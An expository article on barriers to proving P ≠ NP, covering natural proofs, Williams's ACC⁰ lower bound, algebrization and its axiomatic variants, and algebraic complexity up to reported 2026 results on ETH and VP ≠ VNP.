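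For particular functions, however, the assumption is unnecessary. A discrete logarithm is the exponent in an equation such as 2⁶ = 9 modulo 11, where the logarithm of 9 to base 2 is 6. Razborov and Rudich considered the yes-or-no question of whether the logarithm modulo a prime *p* is at most (*p* − 1)/2. At Avi Wigderson's suggestion, they proved that no natural proof can show that this function needs circuits of size 2^(*n*^ε) for any ε > 0. Such a proof would imply that discrete logarithms are that hard to compute. Manuel Blum and Micali had already shown how to build a generator that is secure if discrete logarithms are hard, because discrete logarithms that are hard in the worst case are also hard on average. But the natural property would break this generator, so discrete logarithms could not be that hard, which is a contradiction.

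Another unconditional result explains why lower bounds for constant-depth circuits with parity gates needed a different method from the original parity proof. Noam Nisan had constructed functions that these circuits can compute but that AC⁰ tests cannot tell from random ones. A property that an AC⁰ circuit can check therefore cannot give lower bounds for circuits with parity gates. The original parity proof uses such a property, so Razborov and Smolensky needed something harder to check, such as the rank of a matrix.

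### Williams's way round

The barrier does not cover every lower-bound proof. It has no analogue for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates, because nobody has a workable definition of a random monotone function. It also does not cover diagonalization, which constructs a hard problem instead of relying on a property that most functions share. The blog post *Who's Afraid of Natural Proofs?* (2009) left open whether the barrier was a real obstacle to settling P versus NP. The next year, Ryan Williams found a new lower bound by combining diagonalization with a fast algorithm.

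Williams's result, published in 2011, concerns ACC⁰, which extends AC⁰ with gates that test whether the number of ones among their inputs is divisible by a fixed number such as 6. Smolensky's method works when the fixed number is prime, but it fails for 6. According to *How Ryan's Circuit Lower Bound Works* (2010), most people believed ACC⁰ was in some sense exponentially weaker than P, which is exponentially weaker than exponential time. Yet before Williams, nobody had been able to prove that ACC⁰ circuits cannot solve every problem in NEXP.

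Williams first supposed that they can. Diagonalization gives a problem that a guessing machine can solve in about 2ⁿ steps but not in significantly fewer. An instance of this problem translates into a 3SAT formula with roughly 2ⁿ clauses. The formula is too long to write out, but a small circuit produces any clause from its number. Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Wigderson had proved that if NEXP has small circuits, then a satisfiable formula like this has at least one satisfying assignment that can also be computed by a small circuit, which outputs the value of any variable.

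A guessing machine can therefore guess that small circuit instead of guessing exponentially many values. It then has to check whether any clause number leads to a false clause, which is a satisfiability question about an ACC⁰ circuit with about *n* inputs. Going through the clauses one at a time would take 2ⁿ steps, but Williams designed an algorithm that is faster than trying every input. With it, the machine solves the problem in fewer steps than diagonalization allows. This contradiction shows that NEXP does not have polynomial-size ACC⁰ circuits.

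The proof supplies no test that a large fraction of functions pass. It also does not relativize, because the fast algorithm uses the circuit's internal structure. It is less clear how far the proof gets past the barrier, since there was no strong evidence that ACC⁰ contains pseudorandom functions. If it contains none, a natural proof of the same result might also exist. Cryptographers have better candidates for pseudorandom functions in TC⁰, the class that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can compute. Razborov and Rudich already cited evidence for one that relies on the difficulty of the subset-sum problem.

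The method is very general. Williams had shown that NEXP is not in P/poly if some algorithm for satisfiability of general polynomial-size circuits beats exhaustive search by more than any polynomial factor. Researchers who want to prove that problems are hard therefore have a reason to look for faster algorithms.

### Giving up largeness or constructivity

*Almost-Natural Proofs* (Timothy Chow, 2011) examines how much the theorem depends on its exact thresholds. It defines a property called discrimination, which a function has if it is itself a test for randomness. The function treats its *n* input bits as the truth table of another function with about log *n* inputs. It must reject every table that a small circuit can compute and accept a reasonable share of the rest.

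Razborov and Rudich's argument shows that a function like this cannot have polynomial-size circuits if strong generators exist, because it would break those generators. Discrimination is therefore useful, and an algorithm can check it in nearly linear time. It fails only the largeness condition. The function has to output 0 on a quasi-polynomial number *q*(*n*) of tables, which is slightly more than polynomial, and each of these requirements halves the fraction of functions that qualify. Only about 2^(−*q*(*n*)) of all functions remain, while a natural property needs at least 2^(−O(*n*)).

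So under the same assumption, a slightly smaller property is enough to separate NP from P/poly. This does not prove P ≠ NP, because the assumption already implies it. But it shows that the barrier is quite sensitive to largeness. Someone looking for a proof need not avoid a property that resembles randomness if few enough functions have it.

Giving up constructivity looks less promising. Williams proved in 2013 that showing NEXP to be outside a typical circuit class is essentially equivalent to finding a constructive property useful against that class. Any such lower bound, including the one for ACC⁰, therefore yields a constructive property, even if none appears in the proof, so a proof of this kind has to give up largeness to get past the barrier. Natural proofs also have an algebraic analogue, for circuits that add and multiply, though there is less evidence that the generators it needs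 exist.

### The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis

The theorem depends on its assumption about generators. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a closely related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed this hypothesis in 1999, and it states that 3SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* > 0. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October without human input.

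Both algorithms do more than decide whether a solution exists: they count the solutions. One way to do this is to treat the formula as a network of small tables, one per clause, with a 1 for each combination of values that makes the clause true and a 0 for the combination that does not. For a given choice of values, the product of the matching entries is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up these products over all choices gives the number of solutions. OpenAI's method organizes this sum so that it takes fewer steps than there are choices. For every fixed clause length, the running time is

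2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

and if the number of clauses is proportional to *n*, the factor log log *n* disappears.

OpenAI's proof has a Lean version, and Szeider confirmed that its formal statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. Simpler proofs soon followed, including an elementary 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, reported in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Better versions of such algorithms can start to save time at smaller input sizes, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no "grid" algorithm of this type improves on earlier methods for general 3SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, even with the best choice of details.

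The saving is also small by the standard that matters for natural proofs. The natural-proofs theorem requires only that breaking some generator takes 2^(*k*^ε) steps for some ε > 0, however small, which is much less hardness than the Exponential Time Hypothesis asserted. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent is *n*/√log *n*, which is larger than *n*^ε for every ε below 1 once *n* is large. For example, when *n* = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, dividing by √log *n* reduces the exponent only to about 10²⁹, while an algorithm that took 2^√*n* steps would reduce it to about 10¹⁵.

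The comparison is even less favourable to an attacker who uses a 3SAT algorithm to break a generator. Whether some seed produces a given output is a question in NP, so it can be translated into a 3SAT formula, but that formula has a variable for every gate in the generator's circuit, not just for every bit of the seed. If the seed has 1,000 bits and the circuit has a million gates, exhaustive search tries 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds, while the new bound, again without its constants, gives about 2²²⁴⁰⁰⁰ steps.

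The new algorithm affects only generators with very small circuits. If the number of gates is proportional to *k*, it breaks the generator in 2^O(*k*/√log *k*) steps, so no such generator can have hardness 2^(*ck*). Such a generator could still have hardness 2^(*k*^0.99), which is more than enough for Razborov and Rudich's theorem.

Fortnow made a similar point about NP as a whole in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3SAT adds too many variables. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3SAT in 2^(*n*^o(1)) steps. An algorithm that fast would also refute the assumption behind natural proofs, because it would break every generator with polynomial-size circuits in 2^(*k*^o(1)) steps. Even a 3SAT algorithm that took 2^√*n* steps would not be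 enough to refute that assumption.

Most results derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis need only small changes. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose that the field return to a 1990 conjecture by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt, and prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The October algorithms are consistent with this conjecture. For 3SAT formulas that can be drawn in the plane without crossings, for example, the Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out running times of 2^o(√*n*), and the 1990 conjecture rules out 2^(*n*^(1/2−ε)). Neither implies that secure generators exist, since both concern the hardest formulas, while a generator has to be hard to break on random seeds.

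The new algorithms have also produced lower bounds by Williams's method. OpenAI used its algorithm to find a problem, solvable in exponential time with an oracle for NP, that needs at least on the order of *m*√log *m* gates for infinitely many input lengths *m*. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) extended this to circuits with more powerful gates, in one case with a slightly weaker bound. These bounds are only a little more than linear because the formula given to the counting algorithm has a variable for each gate. If the circuit has many more than *m*√log *m* gates, the formula is so large that the algorithm is no faster than exhaustive search over the *m* inputs. For *m* = 2¹⁰⁰, the bound is ten gates per input, up to a constant factor. Proving P ≠ NP through circuits would require showing that some problem in NP needs more than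 any polynomial number of gates.

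## Algebrization: the limit of turning logic into polynomials

In 1998 Harry Buhrman, Lance Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf proved a circuit lower bound that avoids both earlier barriers. They combined diagonalization, which avoids the natural proofs barrier, with arithmetization, which avoids the relativization barrier. Arithmetization replaces a logical formula with a polynomial that agrees with it on inputs of 0 and 1. Aaronson and Wigderson (2008), in *Algebrization*, proved that the same combination cannot settle P versus NP. This had seemed possible because arithmetization had already produced several unexpected theorems in the early 1990s.

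### From formulas to polynomials

Logical formulas can be turned into polynomials by using 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. Since "*x* or *y*" is false only when both are false, it becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which equals *x* + *y* − *xy*. Applying these rules one gate at a time turns a longer formula into a polynomial whose degree is at most the formula's length.

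The polynomial also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1. At *x* = 2 and *y* = 3, the "or" polynomial gives −1. Such values have no logical meaning, but they help to expose errors. Two formulas with 100 variables may differ on only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, which random tests would almost never find. But their polynomials differ at nearly every point if the range of numbers is large enough. For example, two different one-variable polynomials of degree *d* agree on at most *d* values.

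### The sum-check protocol

IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. For each such problem, some randomized polynomial-time checker exchanges messages with a prover, then accepts or rejects. It accepts every yes-instance with probability above 2/3 when the prover is the right one, and every no-instance with probability at most 1/3 whatever the prover does. Repeating the exchange makes errors rarer.

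Kolokolova illustrates this with a prover who claims that no renaming of vertices can make two graphs identical. The checker picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its vertices and asks the prover which graph it was. If the graphs really differ, the prover, who has unlimited computing power, can always answer correctly. If they are the same graph under different names, the prover can only guess, and the probability of guessing correctly in both of two rounds is 1/4.

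The sum-check protocol of Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan lets a prover convince a checker of how many assignments satisfy a formula. Kolokolova illustrates it with the formula "*x*₁ or not *x*₂", whose polynomial is *p*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 − *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂. The prover claims that three of the four assignments satisfy the formula, so the values of *p* at the four assignments should add up to 3.

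1. The prover adds *p* over both values of *x*₂, leaving *x*₁ open, and sends the result, *p*₁(*x*₁) = 1 + *x*₁. The checker confirms that *p*₁(0) + *p*₁(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
2. The checker picks a random number for *x*₁, say 6, and computes *p*₁(6) = 7. The prover now has to justify the 7 and sends *p*₂(*x*₂) = 1 + 5*x*₂, which is *p* with *x*₁ = 6. The checker confirms that *p*₂(0) + *p*₂(1) = 1 + 6 = 7.
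3. The checker picks a random number for *x*₂, say 4, and computes *p*₂(4) = 21. It then evaluates the original polynomial itself, finds that *p*(6, 4) = 1 − 4 + 24 = 21, and accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed that all four assignments work. It would have needed a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 1 + 2*x*₁. This agrees with the true polynomial only at 0, so the random pick of 6 gives 13 instead of 7. The prover must now defend the false value 13, perhaps with 1 + 11*x*₂. At the random pick of 4, this polynomial gives 45, but the checker calculates 21 and rejects the claim. The prover avoids detection only if a random pick falls where the false and true polynomials agree. Here they agree on at most one number, so a checker that picks from 1,000 numbers has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fooled per round.

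A formula with 100 variables takes 100 rounds, although the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms. Both sides keep the numbers short by calculating modulo a large prime. This gives a finite field, which is a finite number system in which division works. The protocol can also confirm that the count is zero, so a prover can use it to show that a formula has no solution. Nobody knows how to give a short written proof of this for every such formula.

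Adi Shamir extended the method to formulas with "for every" and "there is". Deciding whether such formulas are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. A sum over the two values of a variable replaces "there is", and a product replaces "for every". For example, "for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ such that *x*₁ or not *x*₂" becomes (1 + 0)(1 + 1) = 2, which is not zero, so the statement is true. Each product can double the degree, so after 100 products the prover might have to send about 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients. To keep the degree low, the protocol repeatedly replaces the polynomial with one that has the same values on 0 and 1 but degree at most one in each variable (*x*² becomes *x*, for instance). It uses extra rounds to check these replacements.

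This shows that PSPACE is contained in IP. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation and compute the best prover's chance of success, so IP is contained in PSPACE and the two classes are equal.

### Where an oracle breaks the proof

Almost every oracle makes IP and PSPACE differ, so some step of this proof must fail when the machines have an oracle. Comer and Duve, in a 2023 talk also titled *Algebrization*, traced the failure to the checker's last step. With an oracle A, the formula may contain gates that query A. The earlier rounds still work because the prover does the calculations. But at the end, the checker has to evaluate the polynomial at numbers such as 6 and 4, and A only answers questions about strings of 0s and 1s.

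The checker can finish if it has a low-degree extension of A, written Ã. This is a polynomial over a finite field that agrees with A on strings of 0s and 1s and has limited degree in each variable. For example, if A contains 01 and 10 but not 00 or 11, one extension is *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, which equals −38 at (6, 4). Ã supplies the missing values, so the proof shows that PSPACE^A ⊆ IP^Ã for every oracle A and every such extension Ã.

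Aaronson and Wigderson turned this pattern into a definition:

- An inclusion C ⊆ D algebrizes if C^A ⊆ D^Ã for every A and Ã.
- A separation C ⊄ D algebrizes if C^Ã ⊄ D^A for every A and Ã.

Only one class gets the extension Ã, which is the simulating class in an inclusion and the class containing the hard problem in a separation. This makes every relativizing result algebrize, since a machine with Ã can also look up A. It also reflects what Aaronson and Wigderson could prove, because they did not know how to show that IP and PSPACE are equal when both have Ã.

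### What algebrizing proofs can do

Aaronson and Wigderson showed that the main theorems that rely on arithmetization algebrize. Besides IP = PSPACE, these include MIP = NEXP, which concerns a checker that questions several provers who cannot talk to each other. They also include the 1998 circuit lower bound, which states that MA_EXP contains problems without polynomial-size circuits. MA_EXP is the exponential-time counterpart of MA, a version of NP whose checker can toss coins.

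The proof supposes that every problem in MA_EXP has such circuits. Then the problem of counting satisfying assignments does too, and a circuit for counting can take the prover's place in the sum-check protocol. The circuit can serve as a short proof, with the checker running both sides of the protocol, so the counting problem is in MA. A theorem of Seinosuke Toda implies that every polynomial-time problem of the form "is there a *y* such that for every *z*...?" is also in MA. The exponential-time versions of these problems are then in MA_EXP, so by the supposition they all have polynomial-size circuits. This contradicts Ravi Kannan's earlier proof, by diagonalization, that some of them do not. Only the sum-check step fails to relativize, and since that step algebrizes, the whole theorem does too.

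### Why algebrizing proofs cannot settle P versus NP

The PSPACE-complete oracle A of 1975 also shows that no algebrizing proof can establish P ≠ NP. Let Ã be the unique polynomial extension of A with degree one in each variable. The value of Ã at any point is a weighted sum of A's answers on all strings of the right length. A program can add the terms one at a time, reusing its memory, so computing Ã is also in PSPACE. Therefore NP^Ã ⊆ PSPACE = P^A, but an algebrizing proof of P ≠ NP would show that NP^Ã ⊄ P^A. Extending Ã again doesn't avoid the barrier, because the result is still in PSPACE. Replacing numbers with matrices of polynomial size doesn't avoid it either.

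Ruling out algebrizing proofs of P = NP is harder. It requires an oracle A for which a fast program cannot tell whether A contains any string of length *n*, even if the program can also query Ã. Some extensions reveal this. If Ã has degree one in each variable, its value at (½, ..., ½) is the average of A's answers over all strings of length *n*. For example, *x* + *y* − 2*xy* equals ½ at (½, ½), and multiplying that by 4, the number of strings of length 2, shows that A contains two of them.

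Aaronson and Wigderson prevented this by allowing degree two in each variable. If a program has made *t* queries to Ã and received 0 every time, we can look for a polynomial of degree one in each variable that is 0 at all the queried points. Such a polynomial is determined by its values on the 2ⁿ strings of 0s and 1s, which can be chosen freely. The queries impose *t* linear equations on these values, so some solution equals 1 on at least 2ⁿ − *t* strings. Let *w* be one of these strings. Multiplying the solution by the degree-one polynomial that is 1 at *w* and 0 at every other string gives a polynomial of degree at most two in each variable. It is still 0 at every queried point, but it extends an oracle that contains *w*. The program needs 2ⁿ queries to rule this out, and the rest of the argument follows the 1975 construction.

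### Separating oracles from communication

Aaronson and Wigderson also showed how to get separating oracles from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question about data split between them. Suppose Alice holds the half of A's truth table for strings that begin with 0, and Bob holds the other half. If Ã again has degree one in each variable, each of its values is a weighted sum of entries in the table, so Alice and Bob can each add up their half of the sum and exchange only the totals. If a program answers a question about A with *T* queries to Ã, Alice and Bob can therefore answer it by exchanging about *T* × *n* × log *q* bits, where *q* is the size of the field.

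In Disjointness, a well-known problem of this kind, Alice and Bob each hold a row of *N* bits and want to know whether both have a 1 in the same position. Even with coin tosses, they have to exchange a number of bits proportional to *N*. In oracle form, the question is whether some string *x* makes A answer yes to both 0*x* and 1*x*. A guessing machine needs two queries to confirm such an *x*. For *n* = 100 and field elements of 100 bits, Alice and Bob exchange about 10,000 bits to answer each query to Ã, and each row has 2⁹⁹ bits. A randomized program would therefore need 10²⁵ queries, up to a constant factor. The resulting oracle satisfies NP^A ⊄ BPP^Ã, where BPP is the class of problems that randomized programs solve in polynomial time. Lower bounds for quantum communication give the same separation for quantum computers.

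Other oracles show that algebrizing methods cannot prove NEXP ⊄ P/poly, or even that some problem in NP needs more than a linear number of gates. The barrier is very close to what is known, since the 1998 theorem proves that MA_EXP ⊄ P/poly. It also limits attempts to remove randomness from algorithms. A fast random test can tell whether two polynomials are equal, and Aaronson explains in *Barriers to proving P!=NP and moving this blog* that no algebrizing proof can show how to do this without randomness. Such a proof would use only the polynomials' low degree, and nothing about how they were computed.

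Aaronson and Wigderson see the same weakness in arithmetization generally. A proof turns a short formula into a polynomial and then uses only the polynomial's degree. Some known results use more than the degree. For example, Andrew Drucker found an oracle for which a version of the PCP theorem fails to algebrize. This theorem shows that NP problems have proofs that a checker can verify by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits.

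### A gap in the definition

If two statements hold relative to every oracle, so does anything that follows from them. Algebrization may lack this property. Chen, Hu and Ren (2025), in *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String*, point out that there might be algebrizing proofs, for some class C, of both C ⊆ NEXP and C ⊄ P/poly. Together these would prove NEXP ⊄ P/poly, which does not algebrize. This is possible because the definition is asymmetric. The separation gives a hard problem in C^Ã, but the inclusion only places C^A inside NEXP^Ã, so the hard problem may not be in NEXP^Ã.

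Despite this gap, algebrizing proofs still cannot show P ≠ NP. With the PSPACE-complete oracle, a program can compute Ã from A in polynomial time, so it makes no difference which class gets the extension. The gap matters more for questions such as NEXP versus P/poly. The definition also covers only inclusions and separations, and it does not specify what makes a *proof* algebrizing.

### Barriers as independence from axioms

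*An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova, 2009) proposed a set of axioms instead. A 1992 manuscript by Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani had already given axioms for relativization. The 1992 axioms combine ordinary arithmetic with general facts about polynomial-time functions, for example that applying one such function to the output of another gives a third. Alan Cobham had shown in 1964 that the polynomial-time functions are the smallest class with certain properties of this kind. The 1992 axioms don't require the class to be the smallest, so they also allow classes with extra functions that no fast program can compute.

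An oracle can supply these extra functions. The standard models of the axioms, meaning the interpretations that make them true of the ordinary whole numbers, correspond exactly to P with some oracle. The two oracles of 1975 give one model in which P = NP and another in which P ≠ NP, so the axioms can neither prove nor refute P = NP.

Impagliazzo and colleagues added an axiom called Arithmetic Checkability, which states that every problem in NP can be checked by a low-degree polynomial, computable in polynomial time, that is nonzero exactly when the short proof is valid. Kolokolova's example is the problem of deciding whether a graph has *k* vertices with no edges between them. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if an edge joins vertices *i* and *j* and 0 otherwise, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the proof selects vertex *i* and 0 otherwise. The polynomial is the product of the factors *x*ᵢⱼ + *y*ᵢ + *y*ⱼ − 3 for all pairs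 of vertices, times *s*(*s* − 1)...(*s* − *k* + 1), where *s* is the number of selected vertices. On a path through vertices 1, 2 and 3 with *k* = 2, selecting the two ends gives (−1)(−1)(−1) × 2 × 1 = −2, so the proof is valid. Selecting vertices 1 and 2 makes one factor 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0, so the proof is invalid.

The enlarged set of axioms proves IP = PSPACE and the 1998 lower bound, but P versus NP is still independent of it. Whatever follows from provable statements is also provable, which the earlier definition did not guarantee. The axioms also apply to compound statements, such as "P = BPP and P ≠ NP".

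They fail to prove MIP = NEXP, which arithmetization does prove. Aaronson and Wigderson's version of that theorem algebrizes only because it limits the NEXP machine to oracle queries of polynomial length. Kolokolova objects that this limit weakens NEXP so much that it equals P relative to some oracle.

An even stronger axiom would state that a checker can verify a computation by looking at a few symbols at a time, as in the Cook–Levin theorem. It would exclude so many oracles that settling most open questions from the axioms would be essentially as hard as settling them outright, and the axioms would no longer give a useful barrier.

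Aydinlioglu and Bach (2016), in *Affine Relativization*, kept the oracles and gave both classes the same one. A statement relativizes affinely if it holds whenever every machine has access to the same extension Ã, of degree one in each variable. Anything deduced from statements that relativize affinely also relativizes affinely. Everything that Aaronson and Wigderson had shown to algebrize has a proof that relativizes affinely. None of the statements they had shown not to algebrize has such a proof, except possibly those about quantum computation, which the result does not cover. The result does cover NEXP versus P/poly, where the 2009 axioms had fallen short.

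### Missing strings and new barriers

Chen and colleagues used communication complexity to find new limits on algebrizing lower bounds. They started from the Missing-String problem, which is to find a string that does not appear in a given list. If an oracle contains a list of truth tables, a small circuit can compute any function on the list by storing that function's position and looking up the entries. A machine that solves a problem with no small circuits must therefore produce a truth table missing from the list.

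When Alice and Bob each hold part of the list, they can easily find a string that isn't on it. Suppose Alice has 000 and 011 and Bob has 001 and 110. They add up how many of their strings begin with 0 and how many begin with 1. The list contains three of the four possible strings that begin with 0 but only one of the four that begin with 1, so they search among those. Neither has a string that begins with 10, so 100 is an answer. This search takes few bits of communication even for long lists, so it gives no barrier.

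Chen and colleagues made the problem harder by asking for a string that differs from every exclusive-or of one of Alice's strings with one of Bob's. With the same lists, the forbidden strings are 001, 110, 010 and 101. Neither player can count these alone, because each depends on both lists. If the lists are short compared with the number of possible strings, a random guess is almost always right, but it gives a different answer each time. A problem has one fixed truth table, so a machine that solves it must give the same answer on nearly every run. They prove that in any randomized protocol with this property, the players must exchange almost as many bits as there are strings in a list.

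One resulting oracle gives linear-size circuits at every input length to all problems that randomized machines can solve in 2^O(*n*) steps. So no algebrizing proof can show that any of these problems needs more than a linear number of gates. Aaronson and Wigderson had a similar result using an extension of degree two in each variable. The new extension has degree one in each variable, so the barrier also applies to proofs that relativize affinely.

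The other barriers concern ways to strengthen the 1998 theorem, which shows only that some problem is hard at infinitely many input lengths. Chen and colleagues proved that algebrizing methods cannot extend this result to every input length for promise problems, where the machine must be right only on a specified set of inputs. The barrier holds even if the machine may keep only the runs in which some chosen event occurs, however unlikely that event is.

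The 1998 method also proves only bounds below a half-exponential function, one that gives roughly 2ⁿ when applied twice. Such a function grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than 2^(*n*^ε) for any ε > 0. Chen and colleagues showed that algebrizing methods cannot prove bounds beyond this size for the kinds of problem that the 1998 proof constructs. It is still open whether algebrizing methods could do so for other problems in the same class, the version of MA with 2^O(*n*) time.

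## The algebraic version of P versus NP, proved in 2026

Arithmetization uses polynomials to study logical formulas, while algebraic complexity theory studies how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute the polynomials themselves. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, written VP ≠ VNP. Complexity theorists saw it as a warm-up for P versus NP, but it stayed open for 47 years, during which they found limits on several of the methods they had hoped to use. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture on 23 November 2026.

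### The determinant and the permanent

For a 2×2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*),

determinant = *ad* − *bc*,
permanent = *ad* + *bc*.

For an *n*×*n* matrix, both functions add up products of *n* entries, one from each row and each column. The determinant gives half of these products a minus sign, while the permanent adds them all without changing any signs. A 20×20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products.

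The minus signs make the determinant easy to compute. Adding one row to another doesn't change the determinant, so a program can first turn most of the matrix's entries into zeros, and a 20×20 determinant takes only a few thousand operations. Adding rows can change the permanent, so the same method doesn't work. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant −2 and permanent 10. Adding the first row to the second gives (1, 2) and (4, 6), whose determinant is still −2 but whose permanent is 14. The best known methods for the permanent of an n×n matrix take about 2ⁿ steps.

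Suppose each row of the matrix stands for a worker and each column for a job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Valiant proved that computing it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

### VP, VNP and Valiant's conjecture

An algebraic circuit is a network of gates that add or multiply, starting from variables and constants. A family of polynomials, one for each *n*, is in the class VP (the V is for Valiant) if its number of variables, degree and circuit size all stay below a fixed power of *n*. The determinant is in VP. The row method for computing it uses division, but Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that another algorithm needs only addition and multiplication.

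VNP consists of sums of the form

*f*(*x*) = Σ *g*(*x*, *e*),

where *g* is in VP and the sum runs over all ways of setting polynomially many extra variables *e* to 0 or 1. These settings correspond to the possible short proofs in NP, except that the formula adds up a value for every setting instead of asking whether any one of them works. For the 2×2 permanent, one extra variable is enough. Let *g* be (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)(*ed* + (1 − *e*)*c*). Setting *e* = 1 gives *ad*, setting *e* = 0 gives *bc*, and the sum is the permanent.

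Valiant showed that the permanent is complete for VNP, meaning that every polynomial in VNP is the permanent of a polynomial-size matrix whose entries are variables and constants. His conjecture is therefore equivalent to saying that the permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits. The exception is characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which keeps only the permanent's products that visit all *n* indices in a single cycle, is complete over every field.

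The conjecture was a natural first target because a strong enough proof of P ≠ NP would have settled it too. Peter Bürgisser proved in 2000, assuming the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, that if some NP problem cannot be solved by polynomial-size Boolean circuits, then VP ≠ VNP over the complex numbers.

Valiant also asked how large a determinant has to be to express a permanent. For a 2×2 matrix, changing one sign is enough to turn the determinant into the permanent, since the matrix with rows (*a*, −*b*) and (*c*, *d*) has determinant *ad* + *bc*. No choice of signs works for a 3×3 matrix, and the smallest determinant that expresses its permanent is 7×7. For an *n*×*n* matrix, the known constructions use determinants whose size grows like 2ⁿ. *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025) gives *n*²/2 as the best lower bound at the time, which for *n* = 100 left a range from 5,000 to about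 10³⁰. In October 2026, an OpenAI paper listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) raised the lower bound to cubic.

Lower bounds were easier to prove for circuits of restricted depth. In 2021, Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved that circuits of constant depth need more than polynomial size to compute some simple polynomials. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) describes how Michael Forbes extended this result to every field, and notes that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits of constant depth. For general circuits, the best lower bounds, from 1983, exceeded the number of variables by only a logarithmic factor.

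### Algebraic natural proofs

Forbes, Amir Shpilka and Ben Lee Volk asked whether something like the natural proofs barrier explained the lack of progress, as did Joshua Grochow, Mrinal Kumar, Michael Saks and Shubhangi Saraf. Both groups replaced a function's truth table with the list of a polynomial's coefficients. An equation for a class of polynomials is a nonzero polynomial in those coefficients that equals zero for every member of the class.

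A familiar example is *b*² − 4*ac*, which is zero whenever *ax*² + *bx* + *c* is the square of a linear polynomial. For *x*² + 6*x* + 9, which is (*x* + 3)², it equals 36 − 36 = 0. For *x*² + 6*x* + 8 it equals 36 − 32 = 4, which proves that this polynomial is not a square.

An algebraically natural proof is a lower bound proof that gives an equation with circuits of size polynomial in the number of coefficients. Having such small circuits corresponds to constructivity, and being zero on the whole class corresponds to usefulness. Largeness is automatic, because a nonzero polynomial is nonzero at almost every point. *Lower Bounds from Succinct Hitting Sets* (2023) observes that almost every known lower bound for algebraic circuits gives an equation of this kind.

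The barrier would apply if VP had no such equations. That would be true if small circuits could not distinguish the coefficients of some polynomials in VP from generic ones, just as efficient algorithms cannot distinguish the values of a pseudorandom function from random ones. But algebraic complexity has no long-tested counterpart to the cryptographic generators used in the Boolean theorem, and the evidence is mixed.

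Ramya, Saptharishi and Tengse, with colleagues, gave evidence against the barrier by finding efficient equations for the polynomials in VP whose coefficients are bounded. Over finite fields, their construction is short and does not need the bound. It uses a small set of points such that every nonzero polynomial with a small circuit is nonzero on at least one of them. A counting argument shows such a set exists. In a field with *q* elements, every nonzero number raised to the power *q* − 1 is 1 (modulo 7, for instance, 3⁶ = 729 ≡ 1). So if *v* is a polynomial's value at a point, 1 − *v*^(*q*−1) is 0 when *v* is nonzero and 1 when *v* is zero. Multiplying these expressions over all the chosen points gives 0 for every nonzero polynomial with a small circuit. Because there are far more coefficients than points, some other nonzero polynomial is zero at all the points, and for it the product is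 1. One extra factor makes the equation zero for the zero polynomial as well.

A natural proof of VP ≠ VNP needs an equation for VP that is nonzero on some polynomial in VNP. Having an equation for VP is not enough, because the same construction also gives equations for VNP.

The evidence for the barrier is conditional. Kumar, Ramya and colleagues (2020), in *If VNP is hard, then so are equations for it*, proved that if the permanent needs circuits of exponential size, then VNP has no efficient equations over fields such as the rational numbers. This would rule out natural proofs that a polynomial lies outside VNP. It wouldn't rule out natural proofs that the permanent lies outside VP, so nobody had shown, even conditionally, that the barrier applied to Valiant's conjecture.

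### Limits on rank methods

Many proofs of algebraic lower bounds compare matrix ranks. The clearest example involves tensors, which here are three-dimensional arrays of numbers. The simplest tensors are product arrays, whose entries are *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ*z*ₖ, where *x*, *y* and *z* are lists of *n* numbers. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of product arrays that add up to it.

A rank method uses a linear rule that turns every tensor into a matrix. If the rule turns each product array into a matrix of rank at most *r*, and the tensor of interest into one of rank *R*, then writing that tensor as a sum of product arrays takes at least *R*/*r* of them, because the rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks. These proofs are also algebraically natural, since a matrix has low rank exactly when certain determinants formed from its entries are zero, and determinants have small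 circuits.

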